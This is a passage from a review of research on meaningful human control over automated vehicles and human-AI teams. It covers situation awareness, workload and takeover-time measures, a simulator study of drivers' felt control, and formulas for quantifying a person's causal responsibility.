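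The timing follows almost entirely from the numbers the researchers chose. They gave the driver ten seconds of patience, after which the score shrinks by about 18% a second and reaches 0.7 a little under two seconds later. With 15 seconds of patience, the driver's score would have triggered the search about five seconds later. The policymaker's formula is equally open to dispute. A car one metre over the centre line still scores 0.82, although a solid line forbids crossing it at all. The researchers based the distances and times on studies of cyclists and drivers, but they recognise that the threshold misses much of what human drivers consider, such as visibility on a hilly road. The framework also detects only that a reason is unmet and has no method for deciding which reason should give way.

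*Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) applies a companion model to that choice. It compares four manoeuvres: overtaking with a small, medium or large gap, and staying behind. The model averages each person's score over the manoeuvre, multiplies it by that person's weight and adds up the results. With equal weights, the small-gap overtake ranked first and staying behind ranked last. Giving the cyclist more weight favoured the large gap, and giving the policymaker more weight favoured staying behind. Small changes in the weights could abruptly change which manoeuvre ranked first.

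Suryana's dissertation, which includes both models, contains evidence about what the weights should be. Seventeen of the 18 experts ranked the three people's intentions. Twelve put the cyclist first, five put the policymaker first and nobody put the passenger first. The remaining expert refused, arguing that legal and safety obligations should decide the matter, not preferences. With equal weights, the model gives its highest tracking score to the manoeuvre that leaves the least room for the cyclist, whom most of the experts put first. Averaging over time probably adds to the problem, because brief danger has little effect on the average for a long manoeuvre.

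The companion model includes a "balance function" to stop designers from ignoring anyone. It multiplies the total by 1 when all weights are equal, by less when they are uneven and by 0 when somebody has no weight. For any given set of weights, the multiplier is the same for all four manoeuvres, so it can flag uneven weights but cannot change which manoeuvre ranks first or give the cyclist more room.

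Suryana concludes that engineers can add responsiveness to reasons as a supervisory layer on top of existing controllers, without designing new ones. The simulation scores support this, but it is less certain that they represent people's reasons. The dissertation itself finds that reasons cannot be represented as isolated values or fixed cost terms, because their meaning depends on the situation. The formulas in the two models depend on distance and time, but a car that follows them will treat a nervous child and a racing cyclist alike unless someone adds a term for the difference.

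### Cars in public use

Nobody has applied any of these tests to a car that people can buy. Calvert and Mecacci worked in MATLAB, and the 2025 models controlled simulated cars. After the tests on still images, the CARE-Drive researchers had GPT-4.1 give short answers to make decisions for a moving car in the CARLA simulator. It overtook on an empty road and stayed behind when a car was coming. The closest connection to public roads is the Tesla video, but it shows one car in one situation. The Tesla may have stayed behind because of the line, the cyclist or a limitation of its software, and there is no second run to compare it with.

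Suryana and colleagues suggest that authorities could use reason scores when approving new vehicles, without seeing the manufacturer's source code. They also propose inferring the weights behind a chosen manoeuvre. Many sets of weights lead to the same choice, so an authority would again need varied situations. A test track with a dummy cyclist, removable lane markings and an optional oncoming car could provide them, and would also test perception, which CARE-Drive bypassed by using written descriptions.

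A test of the system's responsiveness would have to include the driver, who can do some of the responding on its behalf. Five of the 18 experts expected the driver to take the wheel and overtake if the software did not. For cars already on the road, the evidence on tracking comes mainly from drivers' reports.

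## Do situation awareness, workload and reaction time show that a driver could take control?

A Level 2 car relies on its driver for some responses, so it matters whether she could take control. Psychologists studied how pilots and drivers cope with automation long before anyone wrote about meaningful human control, and researchers on automated driving have adopted three of their measures: situation awareness (what a person knows about what is happening around them), workload (how hard they are working) and reaction time.

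Situation awareness, workload and reaction time all bear on the practical skill that Santoni de Sio and colleagues include in tracing, the ability to act when needed. A driver could do well on all three without knowing that her car fails to detect stationary lorries, or without thinking that she would have to answer for a crash. In their 2026 simulator study, George and colleagues had to ask drivers separately whether they felt responsible. The three measures also don't bear directly on tracking, because they describe the driver and not whether the car's behaviour changes with anyone's reasons.

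### What taking over demands

To judge whether a driver is able to take over, one needs a list of what she would have to do. *Human behaviour with automated driving systems* (Heikoop, Hagenzieker and colleagues, 2019) gives such a list, using the engineer Jens Rasmussen's division of behaviour into three types. Skill-based behaviour, such as changing gear, needs no conscious attention. Rule-based behaviour follows a learnt rule, such as who has priority at a junction. Knowledge-based behaviour means reasoning through an unfamiliar situation, such as a skid.

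They started with a driver who has just passed the test in a European country. They took 128 skills from a European working group's report on driving tests, 254 rules from the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, and 65 knowledge-based behaviours from advanced driving courses. For each higher level of automation, they removed what the car takes over and added what the driver newly needs. Where a range is given, the number depends on the system and where it can operate.

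| Type of behaviour | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill-based | 128 | 114–127 | 114 | 43–114 |
| Rule-based | 254 | 250–255 | 250 | 66–250 |
| Knowledge-based | 65 | 65–81 | 81 | 34–81 |

At Level 2 the driver loses few tasks and gains 16 knowledge-based ones, most of which concern supervision, such as understanding who is doing what and judging when it is safe to attend to something else. At Level 3 the everyday demand can fall to about a third of the skills and a quarter of the rules, but the driver must still take over on request and may then need everything listed for Level 0. The gap between everyday demands and takeover demands is therefore largest around Level 3. Heikoop and colleagues add that unused skills decay, so the driver may have only a few seconds to think through a manoeuvre that was once automatic. They regard their numbers for Levels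 4 and 5 as largely speculative.

The table gives checking the tyre tread the same weight as an emergency stop, and Heikoop and colleagues acknowledge this and the lack of any empirical test. The table also describes only the job, so it gives no score to individual drivers. Heikoop and colleagues nevertheless conclude that current automation fails the tracking condition, because the driver's intentions and the car's behaviour no longer vary together. A count of tasks cannot support this conclusion, because a car could respond well to a driver's reasons while leaving her almost nothing to do. Their conclusion about tracing is better founded. If the driver knows and does less as automation increases, designers or control-room operators become more plausible candidates for the person who understands the system and answers for it.

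### Knowing what is going on

The most widely used definition of situation awareness comes from the human-factors engineer Mica Endsley, who in 1995 divided it into perceiving what is there, comprehending what it means, and projecting what will happen next. A driver with all three sees brake lights ahead, understands that traffic is stopping, and expects to have to stop within a few seconds.

Researchers measure situation awareness in several ways. In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), they freeze a simulation at unpredictable moments, ask questions such as where the nearest car behind is or what the car in front is about to do, and compare the answers with the facts. In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), they ask one question at a time while the task continues, and record whether the answer is right and how long it takes. The person may put off answering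 until she is less busy.

The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) leaves the judgement to the driver, who rates herself afterwards. It combines her ratings as follows:

- Situation awareness = understanding − (demand on attention − supply of attention)

Two of the three terms concern attention, so the score partly overlaps with workload. If the car leaves the driver little to do, the low demand raises her score even if she has not noticed a lorry ahead.

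*Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) brought together 14 systematic reviews covering at least 477 studies. It identified 38 tools, only six of which researchers had used with drivers. The best evidence concerns the probing techniques and comes largely from *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (Endsley, 2021), which counted how often each technique detected a difference in awareness that researchers had theoretical grounds to expect. SAGAT did so in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 that used it as intended. SPAM did so in 64% of studies. Six of 15 studies found that SPAM's questions harmed performance or increased workload, whereas none of the 11 that checked SAGAT found such an effect.

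These figures favour SAGAT, but Endsley invented it, and the 94% excludes studies that departed from her instructions or had too few participants. The percentages also measure agreement with what researchers expected, because there is no independent record of what a person was aware of. If researchers wrongly expected a difference, a technique that correctly found none would score lower. Journals' preference for positive results would raise the percentages.

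The evidence on reliability is much thinner. *Measuring situation awareness in health care providers* reports internal consistency, the degree to which a test's questions produce similar results, of 0.64 and 0.76 in two studies of SAGAT, and rates this evidence as very low in quality. Internal consistency is also the wrong measure here, since a driver may know her speed and still have missed a motorcycle. An evaluator would want to know whether the same driver in the same state gets the same score twice, and Moens and colleagues found no evidence of that for SPAM or SART.

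SART does worst, and most studies that compared it with the probes found no significant correlation. Endsley argues that people rate their confidence and workload instead of their awareness, and some studies do find that the ratings correlate with both. A driver may also rate her awareness highly because she came through a run unharmed, even if she noticed very little, so SART can miss the overconfidence that an evaluator would like to detect.

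Moens and colleagues recommend SAGAT as current best practice, but it requires freezing the task, which is impossible on a motorway. SPAM could work on a real road, where a passenger might ask the questions during the drive. However, the driver can often see the answer, and a question about the car behind will prompt them to look in the mirror before answering.

Even a perfect score shows only that the driver knew the answers to the researcher's questions, which are usually about traffic. A researcher could also ask about the automation, for instance whether the car will brake for a stationary lorry. Correct answers would then be some evidence that the driver understands the system, at least in the situations covered. This is worth testing, since 11 Dutch driving examiners said in a focus group described by Santoni de Sio and colleagues that nobody is, or feels, responsible for making sure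 drivers understand the assistance systems in their cars.

### Is situation awareness a sound construct?

Some researchers question the concepts themselves as well as the techniques for measuring them. In *Human factors and folk models* (2004), Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued that concepts like complacency and situation awareness resemble everyday psychology more than science. In their view, such concepts replace one label with another instead of breaking it into measurable parts, no evidence could refute them, and researchers apply them to situations they were never meant for. For example, if an investigator attributes a crash to the driver's loss of situation awareness, and the only evidence for that loss is the crash, the investigator has described the crash again without explaining it.

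Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008, in *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation*. They cited many experiments, as well as behavioural, physiological and self-report measures. They also argued that situation awareness is distinct from performance. Brake failure can cause a well-informed driver to crash, and an oblivious driver may get home safely because nothing happened.

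The reply succeeds when researchers measure awareness with probes. SAGAT records right and wrong answers before anyone knows how the run will end, so the results can contradict a theory. Later evidence also fits the idea that awareness helps performance without guaranteeing it. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate positive association between awareness and performance. In sport, where physical ability matters greatly, a review that Moens and colleagues include found that SAGAT scores did not significantly predict performance. The criticism still applies to anyone who infers awareness from the outcome, and partly to SART, because outcomes influence its ratings.

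Researchers have not settled whether situation awareness belongs to one person. Some locate it in the interaction between people, tools and displays, so that a car's warning light may hold information that the driver doesn't need to remember. This view fits the 2018 account of control, which also treats people and devices as one system. It doesn't help with tracing, because at least one human has to take responsibility and a warning light cannot. Moens and colleagues conclude that situation awareness means different things in different contexts, so a score should be reported with a statement of what the questions covered.

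### Workload

Researchers often measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that NASA developed in the 1980s. After a run, the person rates mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. The researchers average the six ratings, sometimes giving more weight to those the person says mattered most.

Researchers can also estimate workload from heart measures, without asking the driver questions. One such measure is SDNN, the standard deviation of the intervals between normal heartbeats, which tends to fall under mental strain. Santoni de Sio and colleagues report that SDNN is useful for following changes in workload during a request to take over. Their evidence is slight, because the pandemic prevented a large simulator experiment and two of the researchers instead ran preparatory studies with themselves as the only participants.

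Heart rate is also an ambiguous measure of situation awareness. In two of three studies that Moens and colleagues describe, a higher heart rate accompanied better SAGAT scores, but heart rate is also associated with workload. A rise could therefore mean that the driver understands the situation or that she is overwhelmed by it. Moens and colleagues add that cardiovascular signals need time to settle and that some tasks are too short for this. Takeovers may be among them, since they usually begin within about three seconds.

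Even if we could measure workload perfectly, we would still not know how much a driver should have. A shorter reaction time is better, other things being equal, but neither more nor less workload is necessarily better. Suppose a driver reports very little workload after half an hour in a Level 2 car. She may be experienced and supervising with ease, or she may have stopped watching. By Heikoop and colleagues' count, Level 2 adds supervisory tasks, so a driver who finds it effortless may not be doing them. A high score can result from careful supervision or a confusing display, or it can mean that the driver has no capacity left for an emergency. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, attributes fatigue both to high workload and to long stretches of passive monitoring. It also notes that low arousal can accompany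 fatigue and that too much arousal can cause a driver to overreact.

Researchers disagree on how partial automation affects workload. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, note that some studies found a suboptimal level of workload and others about the same level as in manual driving. An evaluator would need to know the range of workload in which a given driver supervises well, and NASA-TLX doesn't define one. Workload is more useful for explaining a result, such as why a driver who had her eyes on the road still reacted late.

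### Seconds to respond

Takeover time is the time from a system's request that the driver take control to the driver's response. Intervention latency is the time from when the system starts to go wrong to the person's first corrective action, whether or not the system issued a request. Intervention latency suits Level 2 cars better, because they may fail without warning.

In both cases a computer detects the driver's response from the car's signals. A common rule counts the driver as having responded once she turns the steering wheel more than 2 degrees or presses the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. Some laboratories measure how sharply the steering accelerates, and others stop timing when the driver touches the wheel or presses a button. Liang and colleagues define takeover time by the driver's first conscious input, and they exclude hands on the wheel because they consider it closer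 to a reflex. They detect that input with the 2-degree and 10% rule, although a startled driver who jerks the wheel will pass the same threshold.

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. These yielded 520 average times for different experimental conditions. The overall average was 2.72 seconds, and the averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Nearly all the studies used simulators, and whether the times carry over to the road is a separate problem. Because many studies compared two conditions that differed in one respect, Zhang and colleagues could estimate what each difference does:

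| Difference between the conditions | Change in average time |
|---|---|
| More time available before the hazard or system limit | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device | +1.33 s |
| Visual task without a handheld device, compared with no task | +0.29 s |
| A request to take over, compared with none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |

Drivers take longer to take control when they are given more time. In the most extreme case, 19.79 seconds, participants were watching a 60-second countdown and had no reason to hurry. Zhang and colleagues explain this with a distinction from research on braking, between a driver's ability to react quickly and her motivation to do so. Someone with time to spare checks the mirrors and adjusts her seat. The distinction may also explain why they found no clear effect of age. Several studies compared people in their twenties with people around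 seventy, whose slower reflexes should have led to longer takeover times if those times measured only ability.

A short reaction time can therefore be a sign of trouble. Zhang and colleagues note that the fastest responses typically occur in urgent situations, and that several studies found quick responses with dangerously hard braking or steering. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time*, Sekadakis and Yannis reviewed 51 studies and found that shorter times went with harsher braking and steering, more wandering in the lane and a moderate increase in crashes. This does not show that reacting fast causes crashes, since an obstacle 40 metres away can cause both the hurried response and the collision. But it does mean that a faster response can't be assumed to show more control.

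A driver may intervene late whether or not she is paying attention. Two drivers whose cars drift slightly towards a lorry in the next lane might both wait four seconds before steering. One has driven this route for a year and knows that the car drifts here and corrects itself. She is watching and has decided when she would step in. The other hasn't noticed the drift. Both have the same intervention latency, but the first driver's delay comes from justified trust and an accurate understanding of the system, which tracing requires. A nervous driver who grabbed the wheel after one second would have a shorter latency than both while understanding the car less well than either.

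Measuring intervention latency also requires deciding when to start the clock. A takeover request provides a clear starting point, but without one, a researcher could start when the lane markings disappear, when the car begins to drift, or when an attentive driver could first have noticed. Zhang and colleagues excluded 16 publications that presented a request and a visible hazard at different moments, because it was unclear which one the participants had responded to. In one of them, the obstacle was visible three seconds before the request, which is longer than the average takeover takes.

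The reviews also differ on how traffic affects takeover time. Zhang and colleagues estimate that having to take other road users into account lengthens a typical takeover from 2.15 to 2.58 seconds. Sekadakis and Yannis find that takeovers get about 11% shorter with each step up in traffic volume, and suggest that heavy traffic keeps drivers alert. Both results may be right, since the two variables differ, but an evaluator would not know whether to adjust a score up or down for traffic.

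Nor does the first touch of the wheel complete the takeover. Liang and colleagues define the time budget, the time between the request and the system's limit, as the sum of takeover time and a buffer:

- Time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer

Liang and colleagues took ten studies that recommended a time budget and subtracted the takeover time from the budget in each. On average, drivers needed 2.65 seconds to start taking over, and the recommended budget left them another 6.00 seconds. Takeover time leaves out most of what a driver has to do, such as understanding the scene, choosing a manoeuvre and steadying the car. They write that the driver starts "meaningful human control" during this transition. On the 2018 account of such control, however, a hand on the wheel is neither sufficient nor necessary for it.

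### Ruling control out

Most of these measures are better at showing that a driver could not have taken control than that she could, because taking control requires several things at once and lacking any one of them is enough to prevent it.

| Measure | What a bad result can rule out | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| SAGAT | An informed response, at that moment, to whatever the driver missed | Whether she could act on what she knew |
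| SPAM | The same, with less certainty, since she may have been busy | Whether she knew the answer before the question |
| SART | Very little | Whether she was aware or merely confident |
| NASA-TLX and heart measures | Nothing on their own, though extreme strain is a warning | Whether she was coping or had stopped paying attention |
| Takeover time and intervention latency | Effective control, if she did not respond or had too little time left | Whether the response was the right one |

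Of the three measures, reaction time shows most clearly whether a driver could take control. If a driver has a budget of 7 seconds and responds after 8, she could not have prevented what happened at second 7. She may fail even if she responds within the budget. One experiment that Liang and colleagues cite tested buffers of 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds, and 4 seconds was the shortest that kept collisions below the limit the researchers had set. By that standard, a driver who takes 3.5 of her 7 seconds has responded too late, because only 3.5 remain. An evaluator therefore has to compare each driver's time with the time available. The 2.72-second average doesn't show whether any particular driver responded in time. Crashes come from the slowest drivers, as Zhang and colleagues stress, and a driver asleep at the wheel will hardly affect an average.

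Participants who never react have no takeover time, so researchers usually leave them out of the average, which makes the group as a whole look more capable than it was. When the aim is to rule out control, the number of participants who failed to respond matters more than how fast the others reacted, so a study should report that number first.

None of the measures can show by itself that control is present. The strongest evidence of control would combine them. A driver would have to answer probes correctly, respond with enough time left and choose a suitable manoeuvre, and do so repeatedly in varied situations that she had no reason to expect. Expectation matters because drivers were a second faster at their second takeover, and a participant in an experiment about takeovers expects one. Even this evidence would establish only that the driver is able to act. The evaluator would still have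 to ask her what she knows about the system's limits and whether she regards its behaviour as her responsibility.

A bad result also shows that this driver could not have intervened, but the system may still meet both conditions. Tracing requires one suitable person anywhere in the design or use of the system, and tracking allows the machine to respond. A Level 4 shuttle whose passengers are asleep may therefore satisfy both. A bad result matters more for a Level 2 car, which depends on its driver to catch what the software misses, because no one else can take the wheel within two seconds.

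## Does the control people feel match the control they have?

Awareness probes and reaction times measure what a driver notices and does, but not how much control she thinks she has. That belief matters because she may step in too late if she overestimates her control, or not try to step in at all if she underestimates it.

Psychologists call the feeling of starting and controlling an action the sense of agency. According to George and colleagues' summary of earlier research, it tends to weaken as automation increases, and people who feel they did not cause something are less likely to accept moral responsibility for it. A car could therefore weaken the driver's part in tracing just by how it feels to drive. Conversely, a car may feel controllable when the driver could not prevent a crash, and a questionnaire would then overstate her control.

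### A simulated failure in every drive

To compare people's sense of control with their behaviour, George and colleagues recruited 24 people aged 23 to 36 from the student and research community at Delft. Each wore a virtual reality headset, sat at a steering wheel that could push back, and drove 1.4 kilometres of country road nine times, once by hand and then eight times with automation. The car kept to 50 kilometres an hour, and participants had no pedals and could only steer. They had to overtake a string of cars and motorcycles moving at 40 kilometres an hour, using the lane of the oncoming traffic.

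The automation steered along a path that the researchers had recorded beforehand. Participants completed four drives in each of two modes, in random order. In haptic shared control, the driver and the automation turn the wheel together, so the driver can feel where the automation is steering and correct it continuously. In traded control, only one of them steers at a time. When the driver applied more than a slight torque (0.2 newton metres), the automation stopped steering, and it gradually took over again after the driver had eased off for more than a second.

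In every automated drive, the car's recorded path crossed a motorcyclist's, as though the car had failed to detect him. The car gave no warning and would have hit him if the driver had done nothing. The researchers had told participants that the system might make mistakes in detecting objects and that they had to intervene when it behaved unsafely.

After each drive the participants rated seven statements from 1 to 10. Five were based on the actionable properties proposed by Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, and the other two were about safety and trust. George and colleagues also calculated reaction time, steering conflict and time to collision from the simulator's records. Reaction time ran from the start of the dangerous manoeuvre to the driver's first response. Steering conflict was the degree to which the driver and the automation steered in opposite directions. Time to collision was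 the shortest time, in seconds, that separated the car from a collision with the motorcyclist.

The researchers had predicted 15 links between the drivers' behaviour and the five statements about control:

| Feeling | Behaviour that should go with it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| I had sufficient control | Faster reactions, less steering force, fewer steering reversals, a smoother path, longer time to collision | Slower reactions (slope 0.24); no clear link for the other four |
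| The car understood my intentions | Less steering conflict, fewer takeovers | Less conflict (slope −0.34 for conflict); no clear link for takeovers |
| I understood the car | Less conflict, fewer reversals | No clear link |
| We were working together | Less conflict, less force, fewer reversals, fewer takeovers | No clear link |
| I felt responsible | More takeovers, more deviation from the recorded path | No clear link |

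One of the 15 predictions held, and one link was significant in the opposite direction. With 15 tests, about one would be significant by chance even if no links existed. The link between conflict and feeling understood (p = 0.001) would survive a strict correction for 15 tests, but the link between slow reactions and feeling in control (p = 0.014) would not. The non-significant results don't rule out weak links, because 24 drivers may be too few to reveal them, as George and colleagues acknowledge. Still, drivers who came closer to hitting the motorcyclist did not report clearly less control (slope 0.03, p = 0.62).

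Drivers' feelings and behaviour agreed better in the comparison between shared and traded control. In shared control, drivers reacted sooner, needed less peak force, kept a longer time to collision and took over more often, as predicted. They also rated it higher for sufficient control, understanding the car, working together, safety and trust, but George and colleagues had made no predictions about the ratings and treat these differences as exploratory. Some of the difference in behaviour may be due to how reactions and takeovers were defined. The computer registered a reaction in shared control when the driver's force began to conflict with the automation's, and in traded control when the automation gave up its authority. It also counted takeovers differently in the two modes.

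### Why would slower drivers feel more in control?

George and colleagues first consider complacency, meaning that a driver who feels in control relaxes and reacts late. They think their data contradict this, because drivers felt more in control in shared control and yet reacted faster. But the analysis that produced the slope of 0.24 held the mode constant, so the slope describes differences between drives in the same mode. Complacency could explain those differences even if shared control makes everybody faster.

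The drivers gave their ratings after each drive, so we can't tell whether confidence led to the late reaction or a successful late rescue led to the confidence. A better test would check whether a high rating after one drive is followed by a slow reaction in the next. The researchers have published their data, so others could run this test.

The paper's second explanation is that drivers who react late need a larger correction than those who react early, and so feel that they have done more. If so, drivers who used more force should have felt more in control, but the link between maximum force and felt control was close to zero. The effect of reaction time was also estimated with force held constant. Force can therefore explain the result only if the measure missed it, which is possible because the maximum came from the whole drive, not just the rescue. The exploratory results are mixed.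 In shared control, drivers who had more conflict with the automation felt more in control, as this explanation would suggest. However, drivers who strayed further from the recorded path felt less in control.

George and colleagues also suggest two effects from research on the sense of agency. In sensory attenuation, people perceive their own actions as smaller than they are, so a slight early correction may feel like hardly anything. In intentional binding, the interval between an action and its outcome feels shorter than it is. The simulator study measured neither effect, so these remain ideas for later experiments.

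A late reaction may also be deliberate, and an attentive driver who chose when to steer would be right to feel in control. Distinguishing her from a complacent driver would require a record of where each was looking, which the study did not include.

### Feeling understood by a recorded path

As predicted, drivers felt better understood when there was less conflict, but the controller could not have understood them. It had no estimate of what a driver intended, followed the same recorded path for everyone, and never adjusted its settings to anyone. George and colleagues conclude that the ratings reflect how well the design matched the driver's expectations.

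The participants' written answers support this. Some felt understood when the car began to overtake or lined itself up in the lane as they would have done. One felt misunderstood when it returned to the lane so early that it nearly caused a crash. (Two people sorted these answers into themes, and at first they disagreed on a third of them.)

Tracking requires the car's behaviour to vary with the relevant reasons, but a car can match a driver's preferences without varying at all. Suppose a driver likes to stay out for a long time when overtaking, and the recorded path happens to do the same, so she feels understood. If the researchers swap in a path that returns early, her rating will drop, although neither path responds to her. George and colleagues conclude that designers may be able to make drivers feel understood just by tuning the steering carefully. A manufacturer could therefore raise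 this score without making the car any more responsive, so the statement is a poor proxy for tracking.

The system of driver and car did respond to the driver in one respect. In traded control, the automation let go when the driver pushed, and one participant took this immediate handover as a sign that the car understood. But the automation was responding to force on the wheel, and it would have let go just as readily if the driver had pushed by accident.

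### Firefighters and physicians

Researchers at Delft and the Dutch research organisation TNO have tried to supplement people's reports with checks on what they know and do. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2024), in *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, looked for ways to measure control over a robot that makes routine decisions itself and leaves moral ones to a human. Their study consisted of a discussion among five experts and a proposed method, although George and colleagues cite it as having quantified control. The experts warned that neither good nor bad outcomes prove whether a person had control. They all thought meaningful control is lacking when an overloaded operator misses a decision she should have taken over, even if she had the authority to intervene.

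Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025), in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, then put a version of the method into practice. In their study, 72 participants searched a burning office building on a computer screen with two software agents, one after the other. Each agent estimated the moral sensitivity of decisions such as whether to send firefighters in for a badly injured victim. One agent passed about 71% of decisions to the human and the other about 19%, and the human could always overrule the agent about who should decide.

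The researchers measured five things:

- how much control participants felt they had, from seven survey statements
- how well they knew the situation, from questions during pauses
- how well they understood the agent, also from questions during pauses
- how often they took over or left a decision correctly, from the computer's log
- how morally responsible they held themselves and the agent, from two survey questions

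The researchers converted the five measures to a scale from 0 to 1 and took the lowest as the person's score for meaningful human control. Scores were higher with the agent that left more decisions to the human. Understanding of the agent was the lowest measure in about 39% of cases, and one of the three objective measures was the lowest in about 69%. Using only what people reported would therefore have given a higher score in most cases. The comparison is rough because answering half the questions correctly and giving a middling survey answer both score 0.5, though the two aren't equivalent.

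The log is also not fully independent of feelings. The researchers used a threshold from an earlier survey of 54 people to decide when a participant should have taken over. The threshold was the level of moral sensitivity at which those people would, on average, begin to feel uncomfortable about a machine deciding, so behaviour counted as "correct" when it matched other people's comfort.

Only 53% of the participants noticed the difference between the two agents, although one gave them almost four times as many decisions as the other. The researchers asked an open question, so some people may have noticed the difference and written about something else. But those who did miss it can't have been reliable judges of how much they were deciding.

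In *Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming*, Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) separate felt control from what they call normative control, which they assess by whether decisions comply with official guidelines. Twenty-one people without medical training played a physician allocating scarce hospital beds during a pandemic. They first worked alone. In other rounds, a software agent advised them, took over some of the patients, or decided about all of them by itself after receiving instructions.

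Participants' ratings of their own control did not differ significantly between the four arrangements, even though the software made every decision in one of them. Compliance with the guidelines did differ. It was highest when the human and the agent divided the patients and lowest when the human worked alone and had the most direct control, so compliance is evidently a poor measure of control. Van den Bosch and colleagues also regard it as weak evidence, because a team may comply by coincidence. Some participants broke the guidelines on purpose, keeping an intensive care bed free for a sicker patient they expected later. The ratings of control also have problems, because the sample was small and several participants who reported control told the experimenter that they doubted whether they had done the right thing.

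### A person's share in a decision

Performance and compliance both depend on how good a decision is, while a separate approach calculates how much of the decision was the person's. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, address causal responsibility, a person's actual contribution to what a human and a machine do together. They distinguish this from role responsibility (the duties someone has) and from legal and moral responsibility.

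The formula uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. If a person is equally likely to say yes or no, the uncertainty about her choice is 1 bit. If we already know what she will say, it is 0. Let X be the person's choice and Y the machine's recommendation:

- Responsibility = H(X|Y) / H(X)

H(X) is the uncertainty about the person's choice, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the recommendation. The result is 0 if the recommendation determines her choice, and 1 if knowing the recommendation does not reduce that uncertainty.

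Suppose a quality inspector looks at 100 items, and a light shows red for 50 of them and green for the other 50. She rejects 45 of the red items and 5 of the green ones. She rejects 50 items in all, so H(X) is 1 bit. Once we see the light, we can predict her choice 90% of the time, which leaves this much uncertainty:

- H(X|Y) = 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits

Her share is therefore about 47%. If she followed the light 70% of the time, her share would be 88%. It would be zero only if she always followed the light or always did the opposite.

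Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the formula in a task much like this one. Sixty students judged from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective, with the help of a red or green light. They varied how hard the rectangles were to tell apart and how accurate the light was. The accurate light was right 87% of the time and the poor one 69%. Without a light, an inspector could at best be right about 87% of the time with the easy rectangles and 69% with the hard ones. In a second experiment, 30 students judged hard rectangles using two lights that were equally good at distinguishing defective items from intact ones. One was set to match the inspector's priorities, and the other was set so strongly against missing defects that it showed red for most of the intact items.

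Douer and Meyer first calculated the share of responsibility a perfectly rational inspector would have (theoretical responsibility). They then calculated the share from what participants actually did (measured responsibility) and asked participants to rate their own contribution from 1 to 7 (subjective responsibility).

| Inspector | Light | Theoretical | Measured | Subjective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
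| Poor | Poor | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Poor | Accurate | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Good | Poor | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Good | Accurate | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Poor (second experiment) | Accurate, same priorities | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Poor (second experiment) | Accurate, different priorities | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

The subjective ratings follow the measured shares much more closely than in the driving simulator, with a correlation of 0.94 across the six group averages. This may be partly because the inspectors made 100 decisions with each light, learned after each one whether they had been right, and could compare two lights, whereas drivers in the simulator met one failure per drive. The inspectors also answered concrete questions, such as whether they had relied more on the light than on their own eyes.

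The correlation is between group averages, so it does not show that an individual inspector judged her own contribution well. Further analysis indicated that people based their ratings mainly on how good the light seemed, and less on how much they had contributed. Someone who misjudged the light would probably misjudge her own contribution as well.

The poor inspectors with an accurate light should have contributed 12% but contributed 46%, because they overestimated their own ability. They would have scored better by ignoring the rectangles and following the light. A designer who tried to maximise the human share would therefore be encouraging people to overrule a more accurate machine. Douer and Meyer also conclude that placing a human in the loop doesn't ensure a meaningful contribution, since a rational person with a much better machine will have very little to add.

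The last row is relevant to tracking. The light had the same ability to detect defects as before, but its designers weighed missed defects and false alarms differently from the inspector. A rational inspector should then take back most of the decision, and the participants did. Their share of the decision was high because the light was set to the designers' priorities rather than the inspector's.

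### The options left to others

In traffic, a person's influence often consists of restricting what others can do. George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2025) use this idea in *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions*. Their metric compares the safe movements open to one road user if another behaves as expected with those that remain after what the other actually does:

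- Responsibility = (options if the other behaves as expected − options left) / options if the other behaves as expected

Suppose an oncoming motorcyclist could safely choose among ten combinations of speed and direction if a car stayed in its lane, but only four if the car pulled out. Pulling out would remove six of the ten, or 60%. Real movement is not limited to ten choices, so the 2025 version uses continuous ranges of motion.

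Douer and Meyer's formula uses many decisions to calculate a person's average share of causal responsibility when working with a machine, while the feasible-action metric can describe a single moment between two road users, even if nobody crashes. The metric treats the car as one moving body, so an investigator would still need another way to divide the 60% between the driver and the automation. She would also have to define expected behaviour, which makes a seemingly causal measurement depend on norms.

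### What a causal share leaves out

A driver in the Delft simulator might always let the automation steer, even when it heads for the motorcyclist. Her share of responsibility would be zero under Douer and Meyer's formula, because the automation determines where the car goes. But she would know that the system could fail and would have agreed to supervise it, and she might have plenty of time to act. People can be responsible for what they fail to prevent, but the formula leaves out the duty and the opportunity to act that such responsibility requires.

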